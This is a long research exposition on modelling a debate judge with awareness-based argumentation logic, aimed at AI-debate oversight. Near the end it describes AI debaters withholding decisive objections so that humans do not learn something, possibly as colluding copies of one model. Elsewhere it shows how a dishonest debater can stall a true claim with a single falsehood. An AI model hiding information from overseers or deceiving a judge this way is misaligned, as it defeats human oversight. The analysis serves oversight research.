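Suppose that four reviewers believe the premises of all four arguments and accept all the rules, but have different arguments in mind.

| Arguments in mind | Arguments accepted | What the reviewer believes about the program |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | It is correct |
| a, b | b | Nothing either way |
| a, b, c | a, c | It is correct |
| a, d | none | Nothing either way |

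For the reviewer with a, b and c in mind, the calculation adds arguments in two rounds. Only c has no attacker, so E₁ = {c}. Since c attacks b, the only attacker of a, the set {c} defends a, and E₂ = {a, c}. Argument b is never added, because nothing attacks its attacker c.

Unawareness can also harm a sound claim, as with the reviewer who has only a and b in mind. If the specification excludes empty input, then b has a complete answer, but this reviewer has not thought of it and so stops believing that the program is correct. A debater defending a true claim therefore has to make sure that the judge has the replies to the opponent's objections in mind, even when those objections are bad.

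Adding d makes the harm worse. A reviewer who considers a, b and d accepts b and d, because b defeats a, the only argument against d, and so believes that the program is incorrect. If the reviewer also considers c, which defeats b, then a and d again block each other and the reviewer accepts only c. Whether the reviewer accepts a hand trace therefore depends on a fact about empty input, even though the trace may have nothing to do with empty input. To find out what a missing argument would have changed, the modeller has to rerun the whole calculation, since checking only the argument it attacks may not be enough.

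### Two equal rebuttals and a verdict

The reviewer with a and d in mind accepts neither. Each argument has an attacker, so neither is accepted in the first round of the calculation, and the calculation ends there. This is a cautious policy for someone who can suspend judgement, but a debate judge often can't. Carro and colleagues told their AI debaters that a judge would decide the winner after three rounds of debate, and forbade them to concede or abandon their assigned statements. Under those rules, a judge can easily end up having to choose between equal arguments that neither debater will withdraw.

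The logic also gives no winner for the reviewer with a and b in mind if the other debater has to defend "incorrect", but for a different reason. This reviewer has accepted an objection to the case for the program but has no argument that the program is incorrect. A rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever says "correct" would settle both cases. Instructing the reviewer to pick the likelier answer wouldn't settle them, because the model doesn't represent which answer is likelier.

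Existing systems handle ties between arguments in ways that are easy to overlook. Han and colleagues built a system that checks claims against documents found by a search, treating each piece of evidence as an argument. When two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other, but neither attacks if they are equally credible. Two equally credible pieces that contradict each other therefore both enter the grounded extension if nothing else attacks them, whereas in Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's logic two equal rebuttals keep each other out. A language model then reads all the evidence, along with the credibility scores and a list of the accepted pieces, and answers true or false.

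For debates, Han and colleagues built a different system that gives every argument a strength between 0 and 1. In its neutral setting, the claim starts at 0.5. One argument for the claim and one equally strong argument against it cancel out, leaving the claim at 0.5, and the system counts it as true because it accepts anything from 0.5 upwards. In their preferred setting, a separate model first reads the debate and estimates how likely the claim is, and the system uses this estimate as the starting value. Starting at 0.5 instead made the system less accurate at predicting how real debates and discussions had ended.

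A model of a debate judge therefore needs, besides the logic, a rule that turns beliefs into verdicts. The modeller should choose this rule before looking at the judge's verdicts. Otherwise, whenever the logic assigns the judge no belief, the modeller can pick whichever tie-break fits the verdict.

### What the logic still takes for granted

The judge considers only the arguments in its awareness set, but it reasons about them better than any person could. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel describe their reasoner as "logically competent" with respect to the arguments it is aware of. The *weighing assumption* is that the judge evaluates these arguments by the logic's rules. In this logic, the assumption covers premises, steps and the whole calculation of which arguments survive.

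The premise filter requires only implicit belief, so a premise can pass even if the judge could never work it out. In the debate about prime numbers, an argument that takes the correct total as a premise would pass, and the judge would believe whatever followed from it.

Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel limit this danger by assuming that the judge can tell without inference, for instance by observation, whether they believe the premises of any argument in the awareness set. The definitions do not enforce this, so the modeller has to. In the code review, the judge can read the test log and the specification, so T and S qualify. It is less clear that the premise of d does. If following the trace takes an hour of careful work, the modeller should break d into smaller steps whose premises the judge can check by looking.

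A stricter version would require the awareness set to contain every part of each argument in it, including each premise as a one-sentence argument. The judge would then be aware of every premise and would explicitly believe each one that passed. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel mention this requirement but omit it for simplicity. It would suit a debate judge, though it would not show that the judge could verify those premises.

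Deductive steps raise a related problem. In this logic, whether a defeasible step counts depends on what the judge accepts, and the judge may well accept a poor rule. But a deductive step counts only if it is valid, so the judge is never wrong about whether a deductive step is valid. Checking validity can take a lot of work. The standard method lists every combination of truth values for the atomic sentences, and 40 atomic sentences have more than a trillion combinations. There are often shortcuts, but no known shortcut is fast in every case. Debate exists for judges who cannot do such work, yet in this model they always get the answer right.

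A modeller can partly correct for this. If a judge would accept an invalid deduction, the modeller can add the bad step to 𝒟 as a defeasible rule that the judge accepts, provided that its premises and conclusion could all be true together. 𝒟 cannot contain a valid deductive step, so if a judge would fail to follow a valid deduction, the modeller can only leave the argument out of the awareness set, as if the judge had never heard it. Both corrections require the modeller to know in advance which steps the judge gets wrong, which only experiments with real judges can show.

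### Can the judge's beliefs contradict one another?

Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed rationality postulates, conditions that the accepted arguments in any such system should meet. The arguments that a judge with limited awareness accepts meet some of these conditions.

| Postulate | What it requires | When awareness is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Direct consistency | No two accepted conclusions contradict each other | Holds |
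| Subargument closure | The judge accepts every part of an accepted argument | Holds if the awareness set contains the parts of every argument in it |
| Indirect consistency | The accepted conclusions could all be true together | Can fail |
| Closure under deduction | The judge accepts everything that follows from the accepted conclusions | Fails for every finite awareness set |

In the 2021 paper, Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel show that all four hold if the judge is aware of every possible argument and a rebuttal may attack only the conclusion of a defeasible step. When awareness is limited, that restriction on rebuttals can leave the judge with contradictory beliefs. Suppose one debater argues that the program is presumably correct and that a correct program can ship today, so it can ship today. The other argues that its licence presumably needs legal approval and that a program needing approval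 cannot ship today, so it cannot. Both arguments end with a deductive step. If rebuttals could attack only defeasible conclusions, neither argument would attack the other, and the judge would believe both that the program can ship today and that it cannot. A judge aware of every argument would also consider the argument from "it can ship today" to "it does not need approval", which attacks the second debater's claim that approval is needed. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel therefore let rebuttals attack the final conclusions directly.

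Indirect consistency can still fail. Suppose a reviewer considers three defeasible arguments: the first module is presumably free of bugs, the second presumably is too, and a crash report shows that at least one of them presumably has a bug. Any two of these conclusions can be true together, so none of the arguments attacks another and the reviewer accepts all three, even though the conclusions cannot all be true. To notice this, the reviewer would have to combine two of the arguments into one against the third, and that combined argument is not in the awareness set.

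Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel are not troubled by the failure of closure under deduction, since a judge who accepted every consequence of their beliefs would be logically omniscient again. They find the failure of indirect consistency "more threatening", though they think reasonable people sometimes hold beliefs whose consequences contradict each other. This failure will rarely matter in a debate over a single claim. It matters more if developers split a large question into many small debates and combine the verdicts, because each verdict could look fine even though they cannot all be true.

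A judge aware of every possible argument is not the ideal, because a single unresolved tie would leave that judge with no beliefs that rest on defeasible rules. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the judge would be aware of an argument that combines a and d, whose conclusions contradict each other, to conclude that the office printer is broken. This argument is well-shaped, the judge believes its premises, and it attacks any defeasible argument that the printer works. To defend the claim that the printer works, the judge would have to accept something that defeats a or d, and the tie prevents that. The same construction works against every other conclusion that rests on a defeasible rule. The full argument set that one compares with a judge's awareness should therefore contain only arguments that bear on the claim.

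### Other logics that join belief and argument

Some logics of belief and argument answer different questions about a judge. In *Justified Beliefs by Justified Arguments*, Grossi and van der Hoek (2014) take the judge's beliefs as given and ask how well arguments support them. In their example, the BBC forecasts sunshine in London, CNN forecasts rain, and someone believes it will be sunny and endorses the argument from the BBC forecast. Their logic distinguishes beliefs supported by some argument, beliefs supported by an endorsed argument, and beliefs supported by an endorsed argument that has a further property, such as belonging to a set that answers every attack on its members.

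If a modeller treated the code review this way, adding b to the list of arguments could change whether the reviewer's belief in the program counts as justified, but not the belief itself. The approach therefore suits someone who already knows what the judge believes and wants to assess that belief, but it cannot predict the belief from the arguments. Grossi and van der Hoek acknowledge that logical omniscience returns in their system, and they leave the case where people are aware of different arguments to future work.

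Chenwei Shi, Sonja Smets and Fernando Velázquez-Quesada come closer to computing belief in *Logic of Justified Beliefs Based on Argumentation* (2023). They use argumentation to select which pieces of a person's partly contradictory evidence determine their beliefs. Lorini describes one of their notions, grounded belief, as belief supported by at least one argument in the grounded extension. This is very similar to Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's definition. The main difference is that in the 2023 paper an argument is a set of situations, with no record of its wording or steps.

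Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel compare their own logic with an earlier version of this approach and find that each has advantages. Treating arguments as sets of situations, as the earlier one does, makes it easy to guarantee consistent beliefs, which their own logic guarantees only in part. But it also means that anyone who believes a sentence believes every logically equivalent sentence, however different it looks. Their own logic, unlike the earlier one, can model a judge who accepts a condition in a program when it is written one way but fails to recognise it when it is rewritten. It treats the two forms as different sentences, and the judge may have considered an argument for only one of them.

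Lorini also surveys a separate family of logics that describe what people believe about arguments and attacks. For instance, François Schwarzentruber, Srdjan Vesic and Tjitze Rienstra attach a network of arguments and attacks to each possible situation, so a person can be unsure which network is the real one. A debater has this kind of uncertainty when guessing whether the judge has thought of empty input. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's logic describes only one reasoner, so it can represent the judge but not the debater's guesses about the judge.

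## Updating the judge's belief after each speech

The awareness set, which has stayed fixed so far, changes with every speech in a debate, and a speech may also persuade the judge that an inference is sound or that some fact is true. The modeller therefore has to update the model after each speech and recalculate what the judge believes. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel define four actions for these updates. These actions handle new arguments well but new facts badly, because the only action that gives the judge a fact assumes that the speaker is right.

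### Four actions

| Action | What it changes | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring an argument | Adds the argument to 𝒪, the awareness set | Always |
| Forgetting an argument | Removes the argument from 𝒪 | Always |
| Accepting a defeasible rule | Adds the rule to 𝒟, the rules the judge accepts | The premises and conclusion could all be true together, and the conclusion does not follow by logic alone |
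| Receiving a public announcement | Removes from W and 𝓑 every situation in which the announced sentence is false | The sentence is true, and the judge regards it as possible |

A judge can acquire an argument by hearing it from an opponent, reading it in a book or thinking of it unaided, and the model treats these alike. Rules can also come from any source. Someone may accept that birds presumably fly because an ornithologist told them, or because they have watched a lot of birds. A public announcement, by contrast, must come from a completely reliable source, and whoever receives it no longer considers it possible that the announcement is false.

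The conditions in the last column keep the updated model legitimate. Without them, a judge could receive an announcement that was false in every situation they regarded as possible. 𝓑 would then be empty, and the judge would implicitly believe everything.

The modeller can work out how an action will change the judge's implicit beliefs from the model as it stands before the action. For example, after an announcement that φ, the judge implicitly believes a plain fact ψ exactly when they already implicitly believed "if φ then ψ". Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel prove a full set of such equivalences for implicit belief and awareness. They have none for argument-based belief, and call finding axioms for it an urgent task. Until someone does, the modeller has to change the model and recompute the grounded extension.

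### Harry, born in Bermuda

Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel illustrate the actions with an example adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A woman wonders whether Harry is a British subject. She believes that he was born in Bermuda, and regards four situations as possible:

| Situation | Born in Bermuda | Parents are aliens (foreign nationals) | Birth rule applies | British subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
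| w₀ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| w₁ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| w₂ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| w₃ | Yes | No | No | No |

Under the birth rule, someone born in Bermuda is presumably a British subject. The judge does not accept this rule at first, and her awareness set contains only the one-sentence argument that Harry was born in Bermuda. Five actions follow.

1. She accepts the birth rule. Her beliefs about Harry's nationality do not change, because no argument in her awareness set uses the rule.
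2. She acquires the argument "Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject". It passes the three filters and nothing attacks it, so she now believes that Harry is British.
3. A completely reliable source announces that Harry's parents are aliens. This eliminates w₂ and w₃. She still believes that Harry is British, since a fact attacks nothing until an argument uses it.
4. She accepts a second rule, that if Harry's parents are aliens, the birth rule presumably does not apply to him. Again her beliefs about his nationality stay the same.
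5. She acquires the argument that uses the second rule. It undercuts her argument from Harry's birth, and she stops believing that he is British.

She does not conclude that Harry is foreign. She has lost her reason for thinking him British, and has no argument for the opposite.

The last three actions could have come in any order. If she had acquired the objection first, it would have been in her awareness set but had no effect until she accepted its rule and learned about the parents. Similarly, a debate judge can hear an objection early that starts to matter only when a later speech establishes its premise.

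Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel evaluate the example at w₀, where Harry is a British subject and the birth rule does apply to him. So the second action gave the woman a true belief about his nationality. The only fact she learned after that was also true, yet she ended up with no belief about his nationality and a false belief about the rule. They do not comment on this, but it shows that a judge can be led away from the truth without being lied to, by an accurate fact together with a rule that usually works. Forbidding debaters to lie would therefore not be enough to make the verdict right.

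### What happens when a debater speaks

In the code-review example, the opponent says that the tests omit empty input, so passing them is not a good reason here to think the program correct. This was argument b. If the reviewer is listening, they acquire b, and that much of the translation is straightforward. (The modeller should add the parts of b to the awareness set as well, because the acquiring action adds only the argument itself.)

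The modeller can't tell from the transcript whether the reviewer accepts the step from "the tests omit empty input" to "passing them is not a good reason". That depends on the reviewer, so the modeller has to find out another way, perhaps by asking reviewers about such steps beforehand. None of the four actions removes a rule from 𝒟, so a judge who has accepted a bad rule keeps it, and an opponent can only undercut the arguments that use it.

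The translation fails at the premise. For b to have any effect, the reviewer must believe that the tests omit empty input. If they don't already believe this, the opponent's statement can be treated as a public announcement only if it is true, and debaters can lie or be mistaken. If the tests do include empty input, the announcement is impossible, so the model cannot represent a reviewer who wrongly believes the opponent. It also cannot represent two debaters who contradict each other, since at most one of them can make an announcement.

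### No argument removes a basic belief

A more serious difficulty would remain even if every debater were honest. Suppose the judge uses a basic belief φ as a premise in a longer argument, and an opponent tries to defeat that argument by attacking φ. The attack always fails, because nothing can defeat a purely deductive argument that passes the filters, and a bare premise counts as one since it contains no defeasible steps.

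Argumentation theorists recognise attacks on premises, which they call undermining. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel leave undermining out, arguing that it makes sense only if arguments can have premises the reasoner does not believe, and the premise filter has removed all such arguments.

The four actions cannot remove the judge's implicit belief in φ either. Only an announcement changes 𝓑, and it can only remove situations, so if φ was true in every situation in 𝓑 before, it is true in every situation that remains. Forgetting the one-sentence argument ⟨φ⟩ only turns an explicit belief in φ into an implicit one. The premise filter requires only implicit belief, so this does not affect longer arguments that rest on φ.

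This holds for plain facts, meaning sentences that aren't about what the judge believes, accepts or has in mind. But the judge can lose beliefs about their own mind. Before the announcement, the woman in the example correctly believes that she has no opinion about Harry's parents, and afterwards she no longer believes this.

Suppose a reviewer misreads the test log and thinks that every test passed, when two failed. If the modeller codes "the program passes its tests" as a basic belief, the opponent can never change it. The opponent cannot announce that two tests failed, because this is false in every situation the reviewer regards as possible. They can quote the log and argue that the program presumably fails some tests, but that argument has a defeasible step, so it cannot defeat a basic belief. If the awareness set includes ⟨T⟩, the one-sentence argument that the program passes its tests,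 then ⟨T⟩ defeats the opponent's argument. If the modeller left ⟨T⟩ out, the reviewer accepts that the program fails some tests but still believes that it is correct because it passes them.

People do abandon mistaken factual beliefs during debates, and debate would be of little use for oversight if they didn't. So the modeller should not code a factual belief as basic if the debate is meant to be able to correct it.

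### Treating a speech as testimony

One solution is to let new information reorder the situations instead of eliminating some of them. Wesley Holliday's chapter in *Logic and Interactive RAtionality* (Kurzen, Grossi and Velázquez-Quesada, 2010) reviews several methods of this kind. A person believes whatever is true in the situations they find most plausible. When they learn φ, they might rank every situation where φ is true above every situation where it is false. The demoted situations remain, so later information can promote them again. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel mention plausibility orderings as future work, but to rank arguments by how firmly the reasoner holds their premises.

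Holliday's own proposal fits debate more closely. He distinguishes a public announcement, which has no particular author, from testimony, which comes from someone the listener may or may not trust. His logic records who has said what, and each person ranks the authority of the others on each question. He thinks a listener should suspend belief when two equally authoritative sources contradict each other. In *Epistemic Awareness Logics for Argumentation and its Dynamics*, Yuste-Ginel (2020) sets out plans that also involve trust. One guiding idea is that the outcome of a debate will depend on how far the participants trust new information.

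Holliday's assumption that listeners presume speakers are sincere does not apply to debate judges. Under this assumption, when someone testifies that φ, everybody comes to think that the speaker believes φ. A judge has no reason to think this about a debater who was assigned an answer to defend.

The following repair is a new construction, and neither Holliday nor Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel propose it. Let the judge's basic belief be only that a debater said something, which the judge can check in the transcript. Then add a defeasible rule: the debater said it, so it is presumably true. In the code review, let Q stand for "the opponent says that the tests omit empty input", and let r₃ name the rule that leads from Q to E, the sentence that the tests omit empty input. The rule is a legitimate member of 𝒟, because Q and E could both be true and E does not follow from Q by logic. Argument b, which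 used to start from E, now has an extra step:

b₀ = ⟨⟨Q⟩ ⇒ E⟩

b′ = ⟨b₀ ⇒ ¬r₁⟩

As before, ¬r₁ means that passing the tests is not a good reason here to think the program correct. Suppose the reviewer has in mind argument a (the program passes its tests, so it is presumably correct), b₀ and b′. If nobody replies, the reviewer believes the opponent and stops believing that the program is correct, just as with the original b. But the program's defender can now reply in several ways, with different effects.

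| Reply | Does the reviewer believe the tests omit empty input? | Does the reviewer believe the program is correct? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No belief either way |
| The defender says that the tests include empty input | No belief either way | No belief either way |
| The defender shows that the opponent has already misquoted the tests, so their word is not a good reason | No belief either way | Yes |
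| The defender points to the test for empty input, and the reviewer looks at it | No, believes the opposite | Yes |

A flat denial, in the second row, does not stop b′ from blocking argument a. The denial is testimony, like b₀, so the two rebut each other and the reviewer accepts neither, which agrees with Holliday's advice about equal sources. But b′ stays in the calculation, and nothing the reviewer accepts defeats it. A dishonest opponent can therefore stall a true claim with one relevant falsehood, if the judge would normally trust the statement and cannot check it. Whether this wins the debate depends on who has the burden of proof.

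Attacking the opponent's reliability works better because it undercuts the step from Q to E, and b₀ cannot attack it in return. The last reply uses a public announcement, which is appropriate here because the reviewer sees the test for themselves. This announcement is possible only because of the new coding. Under the old coding, the reviewer had a basic belief that the tests omit empty input, so seeing the test would have been an impossible event.

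The awareness set has to contain b₀ as well as b′. The conclusion of b′ is about the tests as evidence, not about empty input, so b′ doesn't attack the defender's bare denial. If the set contained only b′, nothing would attack the denial and it would win outright.

The construction has drawbacks. It needs a separate rule for each statement, although this lets the judge trust one debater more than the other, or trust both only on some subjects. Trust is still all or nothing. The modeller must also treat the judge's own fallible beliefs the same way, for instance with a rule that the log presumably contains what the reviewer remembers reading in it. The belief that a debater said something is still permanent, so the judge needs access to an accurate transcript.

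### A jury that remembers

In these examples the judge learns from arguments in speeches, but discussion can also change what people have in mind without any argument. *Twelve angry men* (2010), a chapter by Davide Grossi and Fernando Velázquez-Quesada in the yearbook of Kurzen and colleagues, models such a scene from Sidney Lumet's film about a jury in a murder trial. One juror rubs his nose because his glasses bother him. Another, juror A, notices the marks the glasses have left and remembers that the woman who claims to have seen the killing had the same marks.

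In the model, each juror has a vocabulary, a set of sentences he has accepted as true and a set of inference rules. He explicitly knows a sentence if, in every situation he regards as possible, the sentence is true, he has accepted it and its terms are in his vocabulary. All the jurors start with the same three rules:

- if she has marks on her nose, she wears glasses;
- if she wears glasses, her eyesight is in question;
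- if her eyesight is in question, the defendant is not guilty beyond reasonable doubt.

Jurors A and G both saw the marks in court, but neither is thinking about them. Grossi and Velázquez-Quesada use three actions: becoming aware of a term, drawing an inference with a rule, and announcing something one explicitly knows. The nose-rubbing adds the marks and the glasses to A's vocabulary, which alone makes his old observation explicit knowledge. When A raises the subject, G remembers the marks too, before A has stated that the witness had them. A then tells the whole jury about the marks, infers that the witness wears glasses and announces it. Juror C infers that her eyesight is in question and announces that. Juror B concludes that the defendant is not guilty and announces it.

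In the standard logic of public announcements, every juror would have known the verdict as soon as someone mentioned the marks. Here the jurors need several steps to reach it, and different people take those steps.

The model is less suited to the jurors' disagreements. Jurors can announce only what they know, so none of them can lie or be wrong. The rules also have no exceptions. In the film, juror D protests that the glasses might have been sunglasses, or that the woman might be far-sighted. This is a reasonable objection to inferring doubtful eyesight from glasses, but the model cannot represent it, because the rule behind that inference is true in every situation the jurors regard as possible. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel describe their awareness of arguments as a generalisation of this awareness of rules, and they could treat D's protest as an undercut. Grossi and Velázquez-Quesada themselves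 say that belief would fit the scene better than knowledge.

Juror G is the important one for modelling a debate judge, because he hears the subject mentioned and supplies the fact himself. A judge who hears the word "tests" might likewise recall a bug that a similar test suite missed last year, and so think of a counter-argument that neither debater made.

### What the model predicts

To get a prediction from a transcript, the modeller has to say which arguments the judge has in mind at the end of the debate. The simplest option is the *transcript assumption*, which is that the judge considers all the arguments in the transcript and no others. In terms of the four actions, the judge acquires every argument the debaters make, forgets none and acquires none from anywhere else.

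Either half of this assumption can fail without the other. The first fails if a tired judge skims a speech, and the judge may then let a claim stand even though the transcript contains a good objection to it. The second fails if a judge behaves like juror G, who may reject a claim that nobody challenged. Only the second kind of failure casts doubt on the idea that a counter-argument doesn't affect the verdict if nobody raises it.

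The weighing assumption, that the judge evaluates the arguments in mind by the logic's rules, adds predictions of its own. If both assumptions hold, and the judge's basic beliefs and accepted rules stay the same, then:

- Repeating an argument has no effect, because it is already in the awareness set.
- The order of the speeches has no effect, because the calculation uses only the final set.
- An objection that receives a complete answer leaves the judge believing the original claim, as if nobody had raised the objection.

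All three are bold claims about people, and the one about order covers only a single judge. Holliday discusses an example of Roy Sorensen's in which three experts who respect one another vote in turn. One begins in favour of a proposal, one is undecided and one is opposed. If the supporter votes first, the others defer and the vote is unanimously in favour, but if the opponent votes first, it is unanimously against. If a panel of judges announced their verdicts one at a time, the result could likewise depend on who went first, even if each judge weighed the debaters' arguments perfectly.

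A verdict alone rarely shows which assumption has failed. Suppose a reviewer reads a debate containing only arguments a and b, and still says the program is correct. They may have missed b, thought of the answer to it themselves, or noticed b and given it too little weight. They may also not believe that the tests omit empty input, in which case no assumption need have failed. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to ask the reviewer which arguments they had in mind, and whether they accepted the premise and the step in b.

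## Deciding when an unchallenged claim deserves to stand

Awareness logic predicts that a judge will keep believing a claim if nobody raises a good objection to it and the judge does not think of one. This does not mean that whoever runs the debate should let the claim stand, but many forms of debate have a rule that it stands, which can be called the unchallenged-claim rule. The rule is reasonable only if the opponent would probably have raised any objection strong enough to defeat the claim, and this condition can fail in several quite different ways.

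### The rule in contests, prompts and structured debates

In competitive debating, a team that fails to answer an argument has "dropped" it, and in many formats the judge then treats the argument as conceded. Judges in these formats also try not to bring in their own arguments or knowledge. If one team relies on a false statistic and the other lets it pass, the judge may have to accept the statistic despite knowing better. The contest is meant to reward the team that argued better, and a judge who supplied the missing objection would be arguing for the other team.

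Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran policy debates between language models and told the debaters that "Dropped arguments are considered conceded". They told their AI judges to use only arguments made in the debate, but to assess each dropped argument as if nobody had dropped it and then decide how much the missing reply mattered. So a weak argument that got no reply counted as fully conceded under the debaters' instructions, but the judges could still give it almost no weight.

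In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a more careful version, which OpenAI tried with human debaters in late 2019. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and the next round is about one of the challenged objections. The debate ends when there is nothing left to challenge or it reaches the round limit.

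If the debate stops with rounds left, Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that further debate would probably have vindicated the conceded objections, and that the judge would not have accepted any obvious objection to the remaining claims. If the rounds have run out, the judge assumes neither. This seems right, because an opponent who had no chance to object has not conceded anything.

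### Why silence might count, and whether judges may object themselves

The argument for the rule is that debate is zero-sum, so an opponent who knows a decisive objection wins by raising it. If the opponent says nothing, there probably isn't one. Debate could not work without some inference of this kind. In the prime-counting debate, for example, the judge never checks the ranges that Bob leaves unchallenged.

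The inference depends on debaters being able to judge how well they are doing, and the language models that Prasad and Nguyen tested were bad at this. Ten models privately estimated their chances of winning. Their estimates averaged 72.9% before they saw the opponent's case and 83.3% by the final speech, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides finished with estimates of 75% or more. A debater that already expects to win has little reason to search for another objection. These models were from early 2025 and had not been trained to debate, so later models and trained critics may well do better.

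Letting judges use their own objections would give some protection against a poor opponent. Suppose a reviewer remembers a serious bug in a library the program uses, and neither debater mentions it. A contest judge should perhaps keep quiet out of fairness, but oversight is meant to find out whether the program works, and fairness to the debaters matters much less.

The debaters have had no chance to answer an objection that the judge hasn't voiced. If the code reviewer who thought only of the untested empty input had mentioned it, the program's defender could have pointed out that the specification excludes it. It is therefore better to let judges raise objections while the debaters can still reply, as judges could in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. If an objection occurs to the judge after the last speech, it is better to reopen the debate, if possible, than to reject the claim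 immediately.

### Three sets of arguments

Telling when an opponent's silence misleads requires comparing three sets of arguments: those the judge considers, those the debaters can find, and the full argument set, which contains every argument that bears on the claim, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Three arguments from the code review are enough to make the comparison: a (the program passes its tests, so it is presumably correct), b (the tests omit empty input) and c (the specification excludes empty input).

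| Full set | Debaters can find | Judge considers | What happened | Judge's belief | Belief given the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a, b, c | a | The opponent saw that b had an answer | Correct | Correct |
| a, b | a, b | a | The opponent kept b back or ran out of turns | Correct | None |
| a, b | a | a | Neither debater could find b | Correct | None |
| a, b, c | a, b | a, b | The defender could not find c | None | Correct |

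The top three rows have the same transcript, which contains argument a and no objection, and in each the judge believes that the program is correct. The full set of arguments supports that belief only in the top row. The judge cannot tell from the transcript which row they are in, so the unchallenged-claim rule has to be based on knowledge about the debaters. The bottom row shows that a challenge can also mislead the judge if the defender fails to find the answer to it.

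A belief that agrees with the full set of arguments can still be false, because the comparison keeps the judge's basic beliefs and accepted rules fixed. These can lead even a judge who considers every relevant argument to a false belief, as in the Bermuda example.

### How much of the full set the judge needs

The judge need not consider every argument. If the judge considers an argument for the claim, everything that attacks it, everything that attacks those attackers, and so on, the verdict on that argument is the same as it would be if the judge considered them all.

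1. Anything that attacks an argument on the list is itself on the list.
2. In the calculation of the grounded extension, whether an argument enters in a given round depends only on its attackers and on what attacks them.
3. For an argument on the list, all of these are on the list too.
4. Leaving out the arguments that are not on the list therefore changes nothing, in any round, for those that are.

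Pietro Baroni and Massimiliano Giacomin call this property directionality, because influence runs only in the direction of the attacks. An argument that the program is badly documented doesn't affect a unless it attacks a or something else on a's list. If there are several arguments for the claim, the judge needs the list for each, since any one of them can be enough to sustain the claim.

The list may still be far too long for a debate. Argumentation theorists can also settle whether an argument is in the grounded extension with a discussion game, which is much more like a debate. A proponent states the argument, an opponent attacks it, and they then take turns attacking what the other has just said. The proponent may not repeat an argument, and whoever cannot move loses. With finitely many arguments, the original argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning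 strategy, meaning a plan that wins whatever the opponent does.

In the code review, if the full set of arguments is a, b and c, the proponent states a, the opponent replies with b, and the proponent wins with c. If the set also includes d, the hand trace that shows a wrong output, the opponent can win by playing d, because only a attacks d and the proponent has already used a. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a and d block each other.

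A winning strategy needs only one good reply to each attack. Suppose that every argument has ten attackers, down to a fourth level that nothing attacks. The list for the claim then contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 arguments. The proponent needs one reply to each of the ten attacks on the claim and one to each of the 100 attacks on those replies. With the opening argument, that makes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 arguments.

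A judge who has those 111 arguments in mind will accept the claim, whichever of the other 11,000 they also consider. The final replies have no attackers, so they enter the grounded extension at once. They defeat everything that attacks the replies one stage earlier, so those replies enter next, and then the claim. If the full set does not support the claim, some group of objections likewise keeps it out of the grounded extension, whatever else the judge considers.

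A single debate shows much less than this because it follows only one line of five arguments, three of them the proponent's. The judge has to assume that the opponent chose the strongest line of attack and that the proponent could have answered the others. If the opponent chose badly, the judge only sees the claim survive an attack that could not have succeeded.

### Keeping quiet on purpose

Debaters decide what to say partly by guessing what others have thought of. *Building an Epistemic Logic for Argumentation*, by Schwarzentruber, Vesic and Rienstra, starts from the observation that nobody wants to put forward an easily attacked argument unless they expect to be able to defend it. In their logic, each person has a portion of the full argument set, along with beliefs about the others' portions, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on.

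In the simplest version, people who are unaware of an argument believe that everyone else is unaware of it too, so a debater who knows no objection to her own argument must believe that nobody else knows one. Schwarzentruber and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit a beginner with an idea, who may well suspect that some expert could refute it. Their richer version adds unnamed arguments, which a person can imagine but not use. The beginner can then think it possible that an unnamed argument attacks her idea and also possible that nothing does. A debater in her position might withhold a good objection for fear of a reply that does not exist, and the judge would take her silence as a concession.

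Hiding an argument can also be the best move for someone who is certain of their own position. In *Argumentation and Game Theory* (2009), Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson consider people who each hold some arguments privately, reveal as many as they like, and want as many of their own as possible to succeed. A neutral party then computes the grounded extension of everything revealed. They prove that people do best to reveal everything if none of their own arguments attacks another of them, directly or indirectly. An indirect attack is a chain with an odd number of attacks, so success at one end tends to mean failure at the other.

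When this condition fails, hiding an argument can help the program's defender. Suppose the defender knows another argument, g: the specification is out of date, so its exclusion of empty input is not a good reason to overlook such input. Argument g attacks c, which attacks b, which attacks a. Suppose also that the opponent raises b. If the defender reveals a, c and g, then g defeats c, b survives and a fails, so g is the defender's only successful argument. If the defender reveals only a and c, both succeed and the reviewer believes that the program is correct.

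The opponent in a zero-sum debate has an incentive to raise a hidden counter-argument such as g, but can do so only if they can find it. For example, a program's author may be the only one who knows that the specification is out of date. This is a reason to give the opponent access to everything the claimant has seen, including files the claimant doesn't cite.

An opponent may also have a reason outside the debate to hide a winning objection. UK AISI gives the example of a debater that does not want humans to learn something. The risk seems greatest when both debaters are copies of one model, since they may share that reason.

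### When the judge can hear only a few arguments

If an opponent has five good objections but time for only one, it would be wrong to count the other four as concessions. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, in *Debates and Decisions* (2001), ask what rule a judge should follow in this situation. In their model, a question has five aspects, each equally likely to favour Alice or Bob, and the judge wants to decide for the side favoured by more of them. Both debaters know which side each aspect favours, but the judge has time to hear about only two aspects. Neither debater can fake evidence.

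There are 32 ways for the aspects to fall. If only Alice speaks, and may reveal two aspects, the best possible rule gives the wrong verdict in four of the 32 cases. If Alice reveals one aspect and Bob then replies with another, the best rule is wrong in three. One rule that achieves this lets Bob win only if his reply comes from a fixed list:

| Alice shows that this aspect favours her | Bob wins only by showing that one of these favours him |
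|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

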